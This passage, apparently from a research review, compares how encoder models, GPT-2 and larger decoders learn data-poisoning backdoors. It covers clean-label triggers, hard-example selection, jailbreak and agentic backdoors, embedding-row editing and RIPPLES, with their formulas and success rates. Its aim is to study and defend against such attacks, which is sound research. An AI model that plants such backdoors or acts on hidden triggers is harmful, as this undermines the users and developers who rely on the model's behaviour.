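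All of these models can therefore learn a word or sentence backdoor. The dirty-label results already suggested this, and the results with the loss show that clean-label examples don't prevent it either. BERT's ASR for the clean-label rare word on SST-2 never reached 0.90 in 50 epochs without the loss, but reached it in two epochs when the loss was used. The differences between models in ordinary clean-label training are better read as differences in how easily they learn the backdoor.

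A later result also suggests that a backdoor needs few trainable parameters. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT with LoRA, a method that freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only small added matrices. At poison rates between 5% and 10%, the ASR on SST-2 was still between 96% and 99% for word, sentence, style and syntax triggers, although clean accuracy was only 79% with the syntax trigger. They also reported that ASR rose when they fine-tuned the whole model, so more trainable parameters may make a backdoor stronger.

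The attention loss helped much less with style and syntax triggers, where no single token marks the trigger. If the whole paraphrased sentence counts as the trigger, the attention weights on it already sum to nearly 1 whatever the head does, so the loss has almost nothing to improve. RoBERTa's rise from 0.366 to 0.748 with the Bible style doesn't fit this explanation, and why it gained so much more than the other models is unclear.

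When Lyu and colleagues used a rare word as the trigger and applied the attention loss to one layer of BERT at a time, ASR ranged from 0.273 to 0.812, with the best result in layer 8. ASR reached 1.000 only when they applied the loss to all the layers.

### Poisoning the hardest examples

Kirci and Gursoy made the clean-label backdoor easier to learn by changing which examples they poisoned. They first trained a BERT classifier as a stand-in for the victim's model, since an attacker may not know which model the victim will use. They then put the trigger into the target-class examples for which the stand-in assigned the lowest probability to the correct label, a strategy they called "Minimum".

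The table gives the ASR at a 2% poison rate, first with randomly chosen examples and then with the hardest ones.

| Dataset | Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 0.931 → 0.995 | 0.337 → 0.836 | 0.865 → 1.000 |
| SST-2 | Bible style | 0.280 → 0.307 | 0.213 → 0.280 | 0.270 → 0.250 |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 0.363 → 0.553 | 0.243 → 0.557 | 0.260 → 0.523 |
| IMDB | Rare word | 0.065 → 0.939 | 0.061 → 0.053 | 0.077 → 0.900 |
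| IMDB | Fixed sentence | 0.100 → 0.620 | 0.057 → 0.903 | 0.123 → 0.737 |
| IMDB | Bible style | 0.817 → 0.990 | 0.767 → 0.947 | 0.653 → 0.980 |
| IMDB | Syntax | 0.407 → 0.953 | 0.377 → 0.957 | 0.403 → 0.923 |

It leaves out HateSpeech, where most of the RoBERTa runs failed to learn the task, and the fixed sentence on SST-2, where RoBERTa's random run also failed. In that SST-2 setting, BERT's result for the hardest examples is identical to RoBERTa's, with an ASR of 0.740 and a CACC of 0.923. Unpoisoned BERT scored only 0.907, so BERT's entry is probably a copying error.

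With random selection, the averages over the seven rows are 0.42 for BERT, 0.38 for DistilBERT and 0.29 for RoBERTa. Choosing the hardest examples raises them to 0.77, 0.76 and 0.65. RoBERTa still appears more resistant only because of one row, the rare word on IMDB. Without that row, RoBERTa averages 0.75 and the other two models average 0.74.

The attack did fail in that one row. RoBERTa's CACC was 94.4%, so the model had learned the task and mislabelled about 5.6% of ordinary reviews. An ASR of 5.3% is therefore what one would expect if the trigger had no effect. Kirci and Gursoy also tried two intermediate strategies, which chose examples just above or just below a probability of 0.5, and RoBERTa's ASR stayed at about 6% with both.

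The choice of reviews probably didn't cause the failure, because a fixed sentence in the same hard reviews reached 0.903 on RoBERTa, the highest of the three models. RoBERTa can also learn a rare word. With the hardest examples, the word reached 0.836 on SST-2 and 0.985 on HateSpeech, in a run with a CACC of 0.878. The failure occurred only when the trigger was one short word in a long review.

BERT may have been close to failing in the same way. Its ASR for the rare word on IMDB was 0.939 with the hardest examples and 0.957 with those just below 0.5, but 0.172 with those just above. DistilBERT scored at least 0.900 with all three. BERT's jump from 0.172 to 0.957 suggests that a model either learns the trigger or largely fails to, and RoBERTa may need more poisoned examples, or more training, to learn it. Repeating the RoBERTa runs at higher poison rates would be an easy way to check.

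Absolute ASRs do not carry over from one study to the other. On SST-2, a clean-label attack with a rare-word trigger had an ASR of 0.931 on Kirci and Gursoy's BERT and 0.218 on Lyu and colleagues'. Kirci and Gursoy used a cased model, twice the poison rate and batches an eighth of the size. They also drew on a list of five trigger words, whereas Lyu and colleagues used only one. Any of these differences could have contributed to the higher ASR. The large gap between BERT and RoBERTa on this attack appears only in Kirci and Gursoy's set-up, so it may not hold under other training conditions.

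### Choosing examples with a different model

Since BERT chose the examples for all the victims, RoBERTa might have been at a disadvantage: reviews that confuse BERT may not confuse RoBERTa. Kirci and Gursoy tested this by letting different models choose the examples for a fixed-sentence attack. One of them was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and that they trained from scratch. These are the ASRs on IMDB:

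| Model that chose the examples | BERT as victim | RoBERTa as victim | DistilBERT as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.440 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| BERT | 0.620 | 0.903 | 0.737 |
| RoBERTa | 0.847 | 0.863 | 0.737 |
| DistilBERT | 0.723 | 0.910 | 0.780 |

Poisoning reviews selected with BERT or DistilBERT worked slightly better against RoBERTa than poisoning reviews selected with RoBERTa itself. Apparently, much the same reviews are difficult for all three encoders, so an attacker doesn't need to know which of them the victim will train. Reviews selected with the LSTM were much less useful and had no visible effect on RoBERTa.

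The SST-2 results are less consistent. Examples selected with DistilBERT gave an ASR of 1.0 on both BERT and RoBERTa. Those selected with BERT gave 0.740 on RoBERTa, compared with 0.997 for those selected with RoBERTa itself, so the choice of stand-in mattered on this dataset. Examples selected with the LSTM gave 0.810 on BERT, 0.980 on DistilBERT and exactly 0.0 on RoBERTa. That zero looks like another failed training run, but there is no CACC to check it against. The tests covered only the fixed-sentence trigger, so they cannot rule out that RoBERTa would have learned the rare-word trigger on IMDB from reviews selected with RoBERTa itself.

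### What might explain the differences

Few recent studies run the same attack on all three encoders, so few can help decide between explanations. Kirci and Gursoy ran one on all three in 2025. Lyu's 2025 dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, devotes a section to the 2023 experiments. Das and colleagues compared BERT and DistilBERT but used ALBERT, another BERT variant, in place of RoBERTa. Afane and colleagues used a much smaller RoBERTa.

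RoBERTa's richer pre-training could protect it from clean-label attacks by making it a better classifier that relies less on the trigger. The SST-2 results fit this explanation well. Without poisoning, Kirci and Gursoy's RoBERTa was the most accurate at 0.922, followed by BERT at 0.907 and DistilBERT at 0.891. The ASRs for Lyu and colleagues' fixed sentence were in the opposite order, lowest for RoBERTa and highest for DistilBERT. On AG News and HSOL, the three models are about equally accurate, and RoBERTa's resistance disappears. If the explanation is right, RoBERTa should also lose its advantage when the attacker poisons only hard examples, which is roughly what happened.

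Accuracy cannot fully explain the difference. Unpoisoned BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on IMDB, at 0.930 and 0.929, yet the rare word in hard reviews worked on one and had no effect on the other. Afane and colleagues offer a little more support for a link with accuracy, from a medical task with the word "fever" as the trigger. The ASR was 69% on their small RoBERTa, which was 88% accurate, and 94% on DistilBERT, which was 79% accurate. But "fever" occurs naturally in medical texts, so it is a very different trigger from "cf". A more direct test would take several checkpoints of one model, at different stages of pre-training, and see whether clean-label ASR falls as accuracy rises.

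In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa had the highest rare-word ASR on both HSOL and AG News, which suggests that its tokenizer doesn't make rare words hard to learn in general. Tokenization might still contribute to the rare-word failure on IMDB in combination with long texts, but neither study tested the tokenizer's effect directly.

There is better evidence that text length matters. SST-2 sentences average 19 words and IMDB reviews 234, so one inserted word is a much smaller part of a review. Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, inserted a short sentence about a "powerful actor" into film reviews and labelled them negative. At a 1% poison rate on short SST sentences, the attack succeeded every time on both BERT and RoBERTa. At the same rate on IMDB, it succeeded every time on BERT and never on RoBERTa, whose clean accuracy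 was a normal 0.927. At 3% and above, it always succeeded on both models.

This is the same pattern as with the rare word on IMDB, but here the trigger is different and the labels are dirty. It suggests that RoBERTa needs more poisoned examples when texts are long. Nearly all the published success rates are multiples of 1/33, so each probably comes from only 33 test reviews and is imprecise. Zero successes in 33 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, but not with a rate near BERT's 100%.

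Some attacks succeed more often on longer texts. On BERT, Lyu and colleagues found higher clean-label ASRs on IMDB than on SST-2 for all four standard triggers. The ASRs were 0.279 against 0.218 for the rare word, 0.865 against 0.576 for the fixed sentence, 0.842 against 0.384 for the style and 0.779 against 0.361 for the syntax. Style and syntax plausibly benefit because the pattern appears many times in a long review. Kirci and Gursoy found the same rise for the Bible style on all three encoders, but without a clean model's ASR it is impossible to tell how much of the rise comes from paraphrases that garble the review.

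The two studies disagree about inserted triggers. With BERT, the ASR of Kirci and Gursoy's fixed sentence, inserted in randomly chosen examples, fell from 0.763 on SST-2 to 0.100 on IMDB. Training time may be the reason, because they stopped after two epochs, while Lyu and colleagues' BERT needed 35 epochs on IMDB before the ASR of the clean-label sentence first reached 0.90. Long texts may therefore slow the learning of an inserted trigger without preventing it. IMDB also has more training examples than SST-2 and longer, more varied reviews, so a proper test of the effect of length would shorten the same reviews to several lengths and poison the same number each time.

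None of this explains why RoBERTa is so vulnerable to style and syntax triggers on AG News. Its larger and more varied pre-training data might have taught it to recognise biblical English or an unusual clause order more readily, in which case better pre-training would make a model easier to attack. A simpler possible explanation is casing. If the paraphrasing software changes the capitalisation of a news item, that change is an obvious clue in RoBERTa's input but is absent from the input to Lyu and colleagues' uncased BERT and DistilBERT. Among Kirci and Gursoy's cased models, RoBERTa wasn't the most vulnerable to style or syntax triggers with randomly chosen examples. They didn't test AG News, so running a cased BERT on it would be the most useful next experiment.

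Depth seems to matter least. BERT and DistilBERT average 0.46 and 0.45 over the fifteen clean-label attacks at 1%, and 0.77 and 0.76 over the seven attacks on hard examples. Individual results differ a great deal, but in both directions. On AG News, the syntax trigger scores 0.33 higher on BERT, and the fixed sentence scores 0.32 higher on DistilBERT. Das and colleagues took models with a rare-word backdoor and fine-tuned them further on clean SST-2 data. The ASR afterwards was 1.0 on BERT, 0.992 on DistilBERT and 0.38 on ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT but uses the same weights in each. So halving the depth made almost no difference, while a model of full depth lost most of its backdoor. DistilBERT's similarity to BERT may come from the layers it inherited, though, and none of these studies included a six-layer model with weights of its own.

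## Poisoned training data on GPT-2

GPT-2 can also learn a backdoor from 1% poisoned data, although its attention runs in only one direction. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a dirty-label attack using IMDB film reviews that succeeded against GPT-2 on every test review containing the trigger. Clean-label results are weaker and harder to interpret, because several published GPT-2 runs seem to have trained badly.

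### What one-directional attention changes

GPT-2 has a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the rule as $A_{i,j}=0$ for all $j>i$, where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$.

In "a cf lifeless movie", "cf" can affect every other word in BERT, but in GPT-2 it can't affect "a", which comes before it. The backdoor still works because GPT-2's classifier uses the last token, which can attend to the whole text.

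The mask does limit how much attention a trigger can receive on average. Lyu and colleagues measured this average for a trigger at position $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens as

$$\bar{A}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{i,t}$$

In an encoder, each of these weights can be close to 1, so the average can be too. In GPT-2, the $t-1$ positions before the trigger must give it a weight of 0. That leaves $n-t+1$ positions, counting the trigger's own, and each can give it at most 1:

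$$\bar{A}_t\le\frac{n-t+1}{n}$$

This limit follows from Lyu and colleagues' formula and the mask, although they did not derive it. In a text of 20 tokens with the trigger at position 15, only the six positions from 15 to 20 can attend to it. The limit is therefore 6/20, or 0.30, compared with 1.0 in an encoder. If the trigger is equally likely to be at any of the 20 positions, the limit averages about 0.53.

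A low limit doesn't necessarily make the attack less successful, because the classifier uses only the last of the $n$ positions. The attention weight from the last token to the trigger, $A_{n,t}$, can be close to 1 wherever the trigger is. If the trigger is the last token, the limit falls to 0.05, but the classifier then uses the trigger's own vector, so attention doesn't have to move information from another position.

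A backdoor may not need a dominant attention head. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter decoder that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. About ten heads in four layers carried the trigger's information to the last position, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect.

If average attention limited success, late triggers should fail more often than early ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference to ASR in backdoored large language models. Those models generate text, so the finding is only indirect evidence about a GPT-2 classifier.

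Zhang and colleagues put the trigger as far as possible from the last token, which GPT-2's classifier reads. They replaced the first word with "Trump" in 1% of the training reviews and gave those reviews the target label. ASR on GPT-2 was 100.00% with either label as the target, compared with 99.99% and 99.96% on BERT. GPT-2's clean accuracy was 94.4%, about the same as without poisoning. So the trigger can influence the last token even in a long review.

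The fixed position may have made the task easier, because GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Trump" at the start of a text differently from later mentions of the name.

### Clean labels at a 1% poison rate

In 2023, Lyu and colleagues ran their clean-label attacks on GPT-2 with three seeds per setting, as they had for the encoders. They also tested their attention-enhancing loss. The table omits Embedding Poisoning because it isn't a data-poisoning attack.

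| Task | Trigger | ASR | CACC | ASR with the loss | CACC with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 0.403 | 0.816 | 0.965 | 0.915 |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 0.415 | 0.914 | 0.994 | 0.914 |
| SST-2 | Bible style | 0.610 | 0.875 | 0.702 | 0.883 |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 0.356 | 0.914 | 0.513 | 0.833 |
| HSOL | Rare word | 0.112 | 0.913 | 0.798 | 0.954 |
| HSOL | Fixed sentence | 0.696 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.957 |
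| HSOL | Bible style | 0.431 | 0.910 | 0.498 | 0.909 |
| HSOL | Syntax | 0.531 | 0.954 | 0.708 | 0.909 |
| AG News | Rare word | 0.672 | 0.946 | 0.886 | 0.946 |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 0.683 | 0.946 | 0.818 | 0.942 |
| AG News | Bible style | 0.263 | 0.944 | 0.240 | 0.937 |
| AG News | Syntax | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.977 | 0.946 |

Without the loss, the results give no good reason to call GPT-2 more or less vulnerable than the encoders. GPT-2 has the highest average ASR over the twelve attacks, at 0.51, compared with 0.49 for RoBERTa and 0.43 for both BERT and DistilBERT. But in five of the twelve, GPT-2's clean accuracy is four to ten points below its best on the same task. Over the other seven attacks, GPT-2 has the lowest average ASR, at 0.55, compared with 0.56 for BERT, 0.58 for DistilBERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa.

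The rare-word attack on SST-2 is the least reliable. Its CACC of 0.816 means that the models mislabelled 18.4% of ordinary sentences, about twice the usual share. Without any trigger, about 18% of the sentences outside the target class would have received the target label if the errors were split evenly between the two classes, and 37% if all the errors fell outside the target class. The second figure is nearly as high as the attack's ASR of 0.403. The backdoor may therefore be stronger than BERT's or barely exist, and determining which would require the ASR of an unpoisoned GPT-2 and the separate results for each seed.

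The fixed-sentence trigger on HSOL had an ASR of 0.696 on GPT-2 but only 0.10 to 0.12 on the encoders. GPT-2 mislabelled 12.2% of clean texts in this setting, which is too few to produce such an ASR unless texts outside the target class make up less than a fifth of the test set. Something about GPT-2 probably made this trigger more effective, possibly its tokenizer, pre-training text or direction of attention. Repeating the attack with more seeds would show whether the difference is stable.

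The GPT-2 results also partly test the casing explanation for RoBERTa's weakness on AG News. GPT-2 and RoBERTa distinguish capitals, while the BERT and DistilBERT versions in these experiments don't. The syntax trigger results fit the explanation, with an ASR of 0.962 on GPT-2 and 0.994 on RoBERTa but 0.821 and 0.492 on the uncased models. The style trigger results fit much less well, because GPT-2's ASR of 0.263 is closer to the uncased models' 0.141 and 0.169 than to RoBERTa's 0.584.

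### What the attention-enhancing loss adds

The loss raised ASR in eleven of the twelve settings. ASR fell only for the Bible style on AG News, from 0.263 to 0.240, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The largest gains came from inserted triggers, as they did on the encoders. On SST-2, the rare word reached an ASR of 0.965 and the fixed sentence 0.994, both with a clean accuracy of about 0.915. GPT-2 can therefore learn these backdoors from clean-label examples at a 1% poison rate, at least when the attacker also controls the training.

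Some of the smaller gains in ASR may not come from the backdoor. For the syntax trigger on SST-2, ASR rose by 0.157, but clean accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.833. If all the extra errors were sentences wrongly given the target label, they alone would raise ASR by about 0.16.

For the rare word and the fixed sentence on HSOL and AG News, the loss helped GPT-2 less than it helped the encoders. With the loss, GPT-2's ASR was between 0.798 and 0.886, while every encoder reached at least 0.953. The causal mask might contribute to this gap. The loss averages attention to the trigger over all positions, but the mask fixes the weights from earlier positions at 0, so training cannot change them. But the mask cannot be the whole explanation, because the same loss worked almost perfectly on SST-2. Comparing ASR for early and late triggers in the same texts would show how much the mask matters.

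### Why success in text generation is a different measure

Most research on later decoders concerns text generation, where ASR depends heavily on what the researchers count as success. A trigger succeeds against a classifier when it makes the target label the most probable, but someone attacking a text generator may want a particular sentence, a certain tone or an answer that the model should have refused to give.

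In *BackdoorLLM* (2024), Li, Huang and colleagues applied the same attacks to four chat models, varying the attacker's goal. Their rare-word attack reached an ASR of 100% on all four models when the goal was to make the model misclassify sentiment. When the goal was to give open-ended text a chosen sentiment, ASR ranged from 65.0% to 92.3%. The gap was much larger for an attack called Sleeper, which on LLaMA-2-7B had an ASR of 98.8% for misclassification and 5.1% for steering the sentiment of generated text.

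The baselines differ just as much. Without any attack, the four models scored 51% to 57% on triggered inputs in the sentiment classification task, about what one would expect if half the test texts already belonged to the target class.

In jailbreaking, the trigger is supposed to make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Before the attack, Mistral-7B answered 83.2% of these requests with the trigger and 84.5% without it. After the rare-word attack, it answered 89.8% with the trigger and 57.9% without it. The attack's main effect was therefore to make the model refuse more often when the trigger was absent, which the ASR of 89.8% does not show on its own.

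### GPT-2 beside later decoders

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran a jailbreaking attack on GPT-2 and three later decoders. They fine-tuned each model on 400 harmful instructions that contained the trigger "BadMagic" and were paired with harmful answers, and on 400 without the trigger that were paired with refusals. ASR was the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model did not refuse, and clean accuracy was the share of harmful requests without the trigger that it refused.

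The last two columns of the table, calculated from the first two, give the share of requests that each model failed to refuse without the trigger and how many percentage points the trigger added.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Not refused without the trigger | Added by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 74.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 89.47% | 84.2% | 15.8% | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 68.0 |
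| TinyLlama | 85.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 84.4 |

GPT-2 has the highest attack success rate (ASR) and TinyLlama the lowest, but the trigger changed TinyLlama's behaviour the most. TinyLlama refused almost everything without the trigger, so its behaviour could change more. A ranking by ASR alone partly reflects how often each model would have answered without the trigger.

Makhlouf and colleagues attributed the order mainly to architecture and concluded that models outside the LLaMA family, such as GPT-2, are easier to attack. Only GPT-2 supports that conclusion, because Mistral-7B, which is also outside the family, has a slightly lower ASR than LLaMA2-7B. Architecture doesn't explain the clean accuracies either, since the two LLaMA models differ by 14.5 points.

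Model size cannot explain the order of the ASRs. Makhlouf and colleagues compared TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) with LLaMA2-7B and suggested that larger models learn the backdoor better but preserve their clean behaviour less well. GPT-2's results contradict both suggestions. It has the highest ASR and ties for the lowest clean accuracy, although even its largest version has only about 1.5 billion parameters.

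Earlier training is a more plausible explanation. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next token and had no safety training, so it had to learn to refuse from the 400 refusals. A model that has barely learned to refuse will often fail to do so, and any response other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. But the models differed in size, architecture and training, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation. A useful control would be to fine-tune each model on the refusals alone and then test it with the trigger.

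The differences may also be partly due to chance. LLaMA2-7B's ASR of 89.47% equals 17/19, its clean accuracy equals 16/19, and the 78.9% reported for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B equals 15/19, so some of these figures may come from as few as 19 requests. Even with 100 requests per model, the gap in ASR between GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

None of these figures can be compared directly with GPT-2's clean-label results in classification. Makhlouf and colleagues poisoned half of their training examples, while Lyu and colleagues poisoned only 1%. In Makhlouf and colleagues' data, the trigger alone determined whether the correct response was an answer or a refusal.

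### Larger decoders

Recent evidence mostly suggests that larger decoders learn backdoors more readily from the same poisoned data. The clearest comparison is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who pre-trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make a model run the attacker's command. With the more effective of two triggers, ASR was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

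These rates are also based on a generous definition of success. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%.

Fine-tuning studies also found higher ASR in larger models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested three attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder models that write hardware designs, and average ASR rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. In Li and colleagues' experiments with five attacks on LLaMA-2, average ASR rose from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 57% at 13 billion for sentiment steering, and from 84% to 90% for jailbreaking.

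Some attacks have an ASR close to 100% at every model size tested, so they show no trend with size. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used input length as the trigger, found this in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the amount of clean data grew with model size, as it usually does in practice. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

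In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on ASR. Comparing decoders at the same poison rate can therefore mislead if their datasets differ in size.

Two studies reached different results on how model size affects backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) found that backdoors in larger models were more robust to changes in prompt wording. The largest model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, had an ASR above 90% on all twelve wordings not seen during poisoning. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), however, larger models needed more poisoned data. A 3% poison rate gave an ASR of 100% on LLaMA-7B, but the 13-billion and 30-billion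 versions needed at least 5% and 10%, respectively, for similar results. The attack's multi-part trigger may be harder to learn, and the larger models may have needed different training settings.

If the recent trend extends down to GPT-2's size, the smallest GPT-2 should be harder to backdoor than later decoders. Makhlouf and colleagues' results appear to contradict this, but they poisoned half of the data, and at that rate even a model that learns slowly could reach a high ASR. GPT-2 would allow a better test because OpenAI released it in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with the same tokenizer and pre-training objective. Running one clean-label attack on all four, with the same numbers of poisoned examples, would come much closer to isolating the effect of size.

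## Why editing a word embedding works on BERT and fails on RoBERTa

Yang and colleagues introduced Embedding Poisoning (EP), which changes only the trigger's embedding row, in March 2021. It worked almost perfectly on BERT. In an October 2023 comparison of ten attacks, Lyu and colleagues ran EP on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 but left out RoBERTa because the attack did not work normally on it. RoBERTa's tokenizer could contribute to the failure, since it determines which rows a trigger word uses, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because GPT-2 splits text in the same way.

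### How the attack works

Yang and colleagues started with a BERT classifier that already performed its task. They inserted a rare word at random positions in a batch of texts, gave every text the target label and computed the gradient of the loss. Ordinary training would use that gradient to adjust all 110 million parameters, but EP adjusts only the trigger's row. If $e$ is the current row, $e_0$ the original one and $\alpha$ the step size, each step is

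$$e'=e-\alpha\nabla_e\mathcal{L},\qquad e\leftarrow e'\,\frac{\lVert e_0\rVert}{\lVert e'\rVert}$$

The first part moves the row in whatever direction makes the target label more likely. The second rescales the result to the row's original length, so only the row's direction changes. Yang and colleagues did this to make the edit less noticeable. A row has 768 numbers, about 0.0007% of BERT's parameters.

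The classifier uses the edited row only when the trigger's token is in the text, so its probabilities on any other text are exactly the same as before. But a GPT-2 that generates text also uses the embedding table to score candidates for the next token, so a changed row would slightly affect every output.

### Results on BERT

Yang and colleagues tested EP on three sets of reviews (SST-2, IMDb and Amazon) and two tasks with pairs of texts. In QNLI, the model judges whether a passage answers a question, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. They also tested a version that needs no task data and learns the row from Wikipedia text instead. All figures are percentages.

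| Dataset | CACC before | CACC after | ASR, row learned from task data | ASR, row learned from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 92.55 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| IMDb | 93.58 | 93.57 | 99.24 | 98.61 |
| Amazon | 97.03 | 97.00 | 100.00 | 99.94 |
| QNLI | 91.56 | 91.56 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| QQP | 91.41 | 91.38 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Before the edit, the same trigger had an ASR of 8.96% on SST-2, 8.58% on IMDb and 2.88% on Amazon, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the attack's success.

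Accuracy fell slightly on three datasets. The drops amount to two or three of the 25,000 IMDb test reviews, about 120 of the 400,000 Amazon reviews and about 12 of the 40,000 question pairs. On each dataset, the drop was the same whichever texts Yang and colleagues used to learn the row. The most likely reason is that a few ordinary texts contain the trigger's token, and the edited row changes the model's predictions for the same ones each time. The small drops suggest that the tokenizer uses this token in few ordinary words, because a row that many words shared would have lowered accuracy far more.

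The Wikipedia version works because every parameter except the trigger's word embedding stays fixed, so training on unrelated text cannot damage the rest of the model. When Yang and colleagues trained the whole model on poisoned Wikipedia text, CACC fell to 62.39% on SST-2 and 50.08% on IMDb, since the model was learning from text unrelated to its task. They support the method with a theorem that if a trigger works in every possible sequence of words, it also works in every sentence of a real dataset, which is true by definition. Whether a sample of Wikipedia sentences can stand in for all possible sequences is an empirical question, and on these five datasets it could.

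A row learned from one dataset did not always work well on another. A row learned from SST-2 had an ASR of 95.86% on IMDb but only 73.11% on Amazon, whereas one learned from IMDb reached 99.98% on Amazon. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop to SST-2's short sentences. Length can't be the only reason, because the ASR fell less on IMDb, whose reviews are about three times as long as Amazon's. The difference may arise because the researchers inserted one trigger per 100 words, so a typical IMDb review contained two or more copies and a typical Amazon review only one.

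Several edits can coexist in one model. On SST-5, a five-class version of the film-review task, Yang and colleagues edited five rows, one for each class. Each trigger produced its own label nearly 100% of the time, and CACC stayed at 54.59%.

### What survives fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives a victim's fine-tuning by training the edited model on clean data for three epochs. They compared EP with two attacks that change the whole model. One trains the model on examples with a rare-word trigger, and the other is RIPPLES, an earlier method from Kurita and colleagues. The table shows ASR after fine-tuning, in percent.

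| Attacker's data | Victim's data | Rare-word training | RIPPLES | EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 94.16 | 99.53 | 100.00 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.59 | 98.11 | 98.84 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 34.60 | 98.21 | 98.33 |

EP survived in all four cases, and CACC was at most 0.23 points below a clean model's. The edited row persists because its token rarely occurs in the victim's data. Fine-tuning changes the other layers, but evidently not enough to stop the row from pushing the prediction towards the target label.

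RIPPLES also relies on rare words keeping their rows, but it constructs the new row differently. Kurita and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier to find ten words that indicate the target class. For positive film reviews, these included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful". They then gave the trigger the average of those words' rows:

$$v_{\text{replace}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i$$

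They called this step embedding surgery. Next, they trained the whole model on poisoned examples, with a penalty for changes that fine-tuning would tend to undo:

$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\max\left(0,\,-\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

Here $L_P$ is the loss on triggered inputs, $L_{FT}$ is the victim's fine-tuning loss, or an estimate of it from similar data, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is positive only when the two gradients point in opposing directions, in which case a fine-tuning step that lowers $L_{FT}$ will raise $L_P$ and weaken the backdoor.

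Kurita and colleagues measured what each part of RIPPLES contributes when BERT is fine-tuned on SST-2 with a high learning rate and small batches, which made the backdoor harder to preserve. ASR was 6.3% without an attack, 38.6% with the replaced rows alone, 50.5% with the penalised training alone and 63.1% with both. Replacing the rows therefore has an effect by itself, but RIPPLES also depends on changes to the rest of the model. EP depends entirely on the edited row, so no other change can compensate if the edit goes to the wrong row.

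### What is known about the failure on RoBERTa

Lyu and colleagues report dashes instead of scores for EP on RoBERTa. Their only explanation is one sentence in an appendix, which attributes the abnormal performance to EP's "attack mechanism". They don't say whether the ASR was low, clean accuracy fell, or the embedding row didn't change. These problems would have different causes.

RoBERTa can learn a rare-word trigger when training updates all its weights, since ordinary data poisoning with dirty labels reached an ASR of 0.999. The difficulty must come from changing only one row of the embedding matrix.

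EP assumes that each trigger has exactly one row in the embedding table. It starts by looking up the trigger's position in that table, and it doesn't cover words that the tokenizer splits. This could go wrong in two ways.

The edit could miss the row the model uses, since byte-level BPE can give a word different rows with and without a leading space. Vocabulary listings mark the space with "Ġ", as in the entry "Ġquick" in Keras' *roberta tokenizer* documentation. If "cf" and "Ġcf" were both tokens, an attacker who looked up "cf" would get the row for a text that begins with "cf", but in the middle of a sentence the model would use the row for "Ġcf". The edited row would then have a gradient of zero in every example except the few that start with the trigger, so training would hardly change it. ASR would stay near the clean model's level, and CACC would not change.

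The edit could also change a row that ordinary words share. Suppose a tokenizer split "tq" into "t" and "q". Changing the row for "t" would affect every other text in which "t" is a separate token, including texts with unusual words that the tokenizer breaks into small pieces. The ASR might be high, but CACC would fall because some clean texts would trigger the backdoor.

Like byte-level BPE, WordPiece splits some words into pieces. In an example from the language-model library PaddleNLP, BERT's tokenizer splits "puppeteer" into "puppet" and "##eer". An attacker who edited the embedding of "##eer" would change the model's response to "puppeteer" and to any other word whose last piece is "##eer".

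### Do the triggers split?

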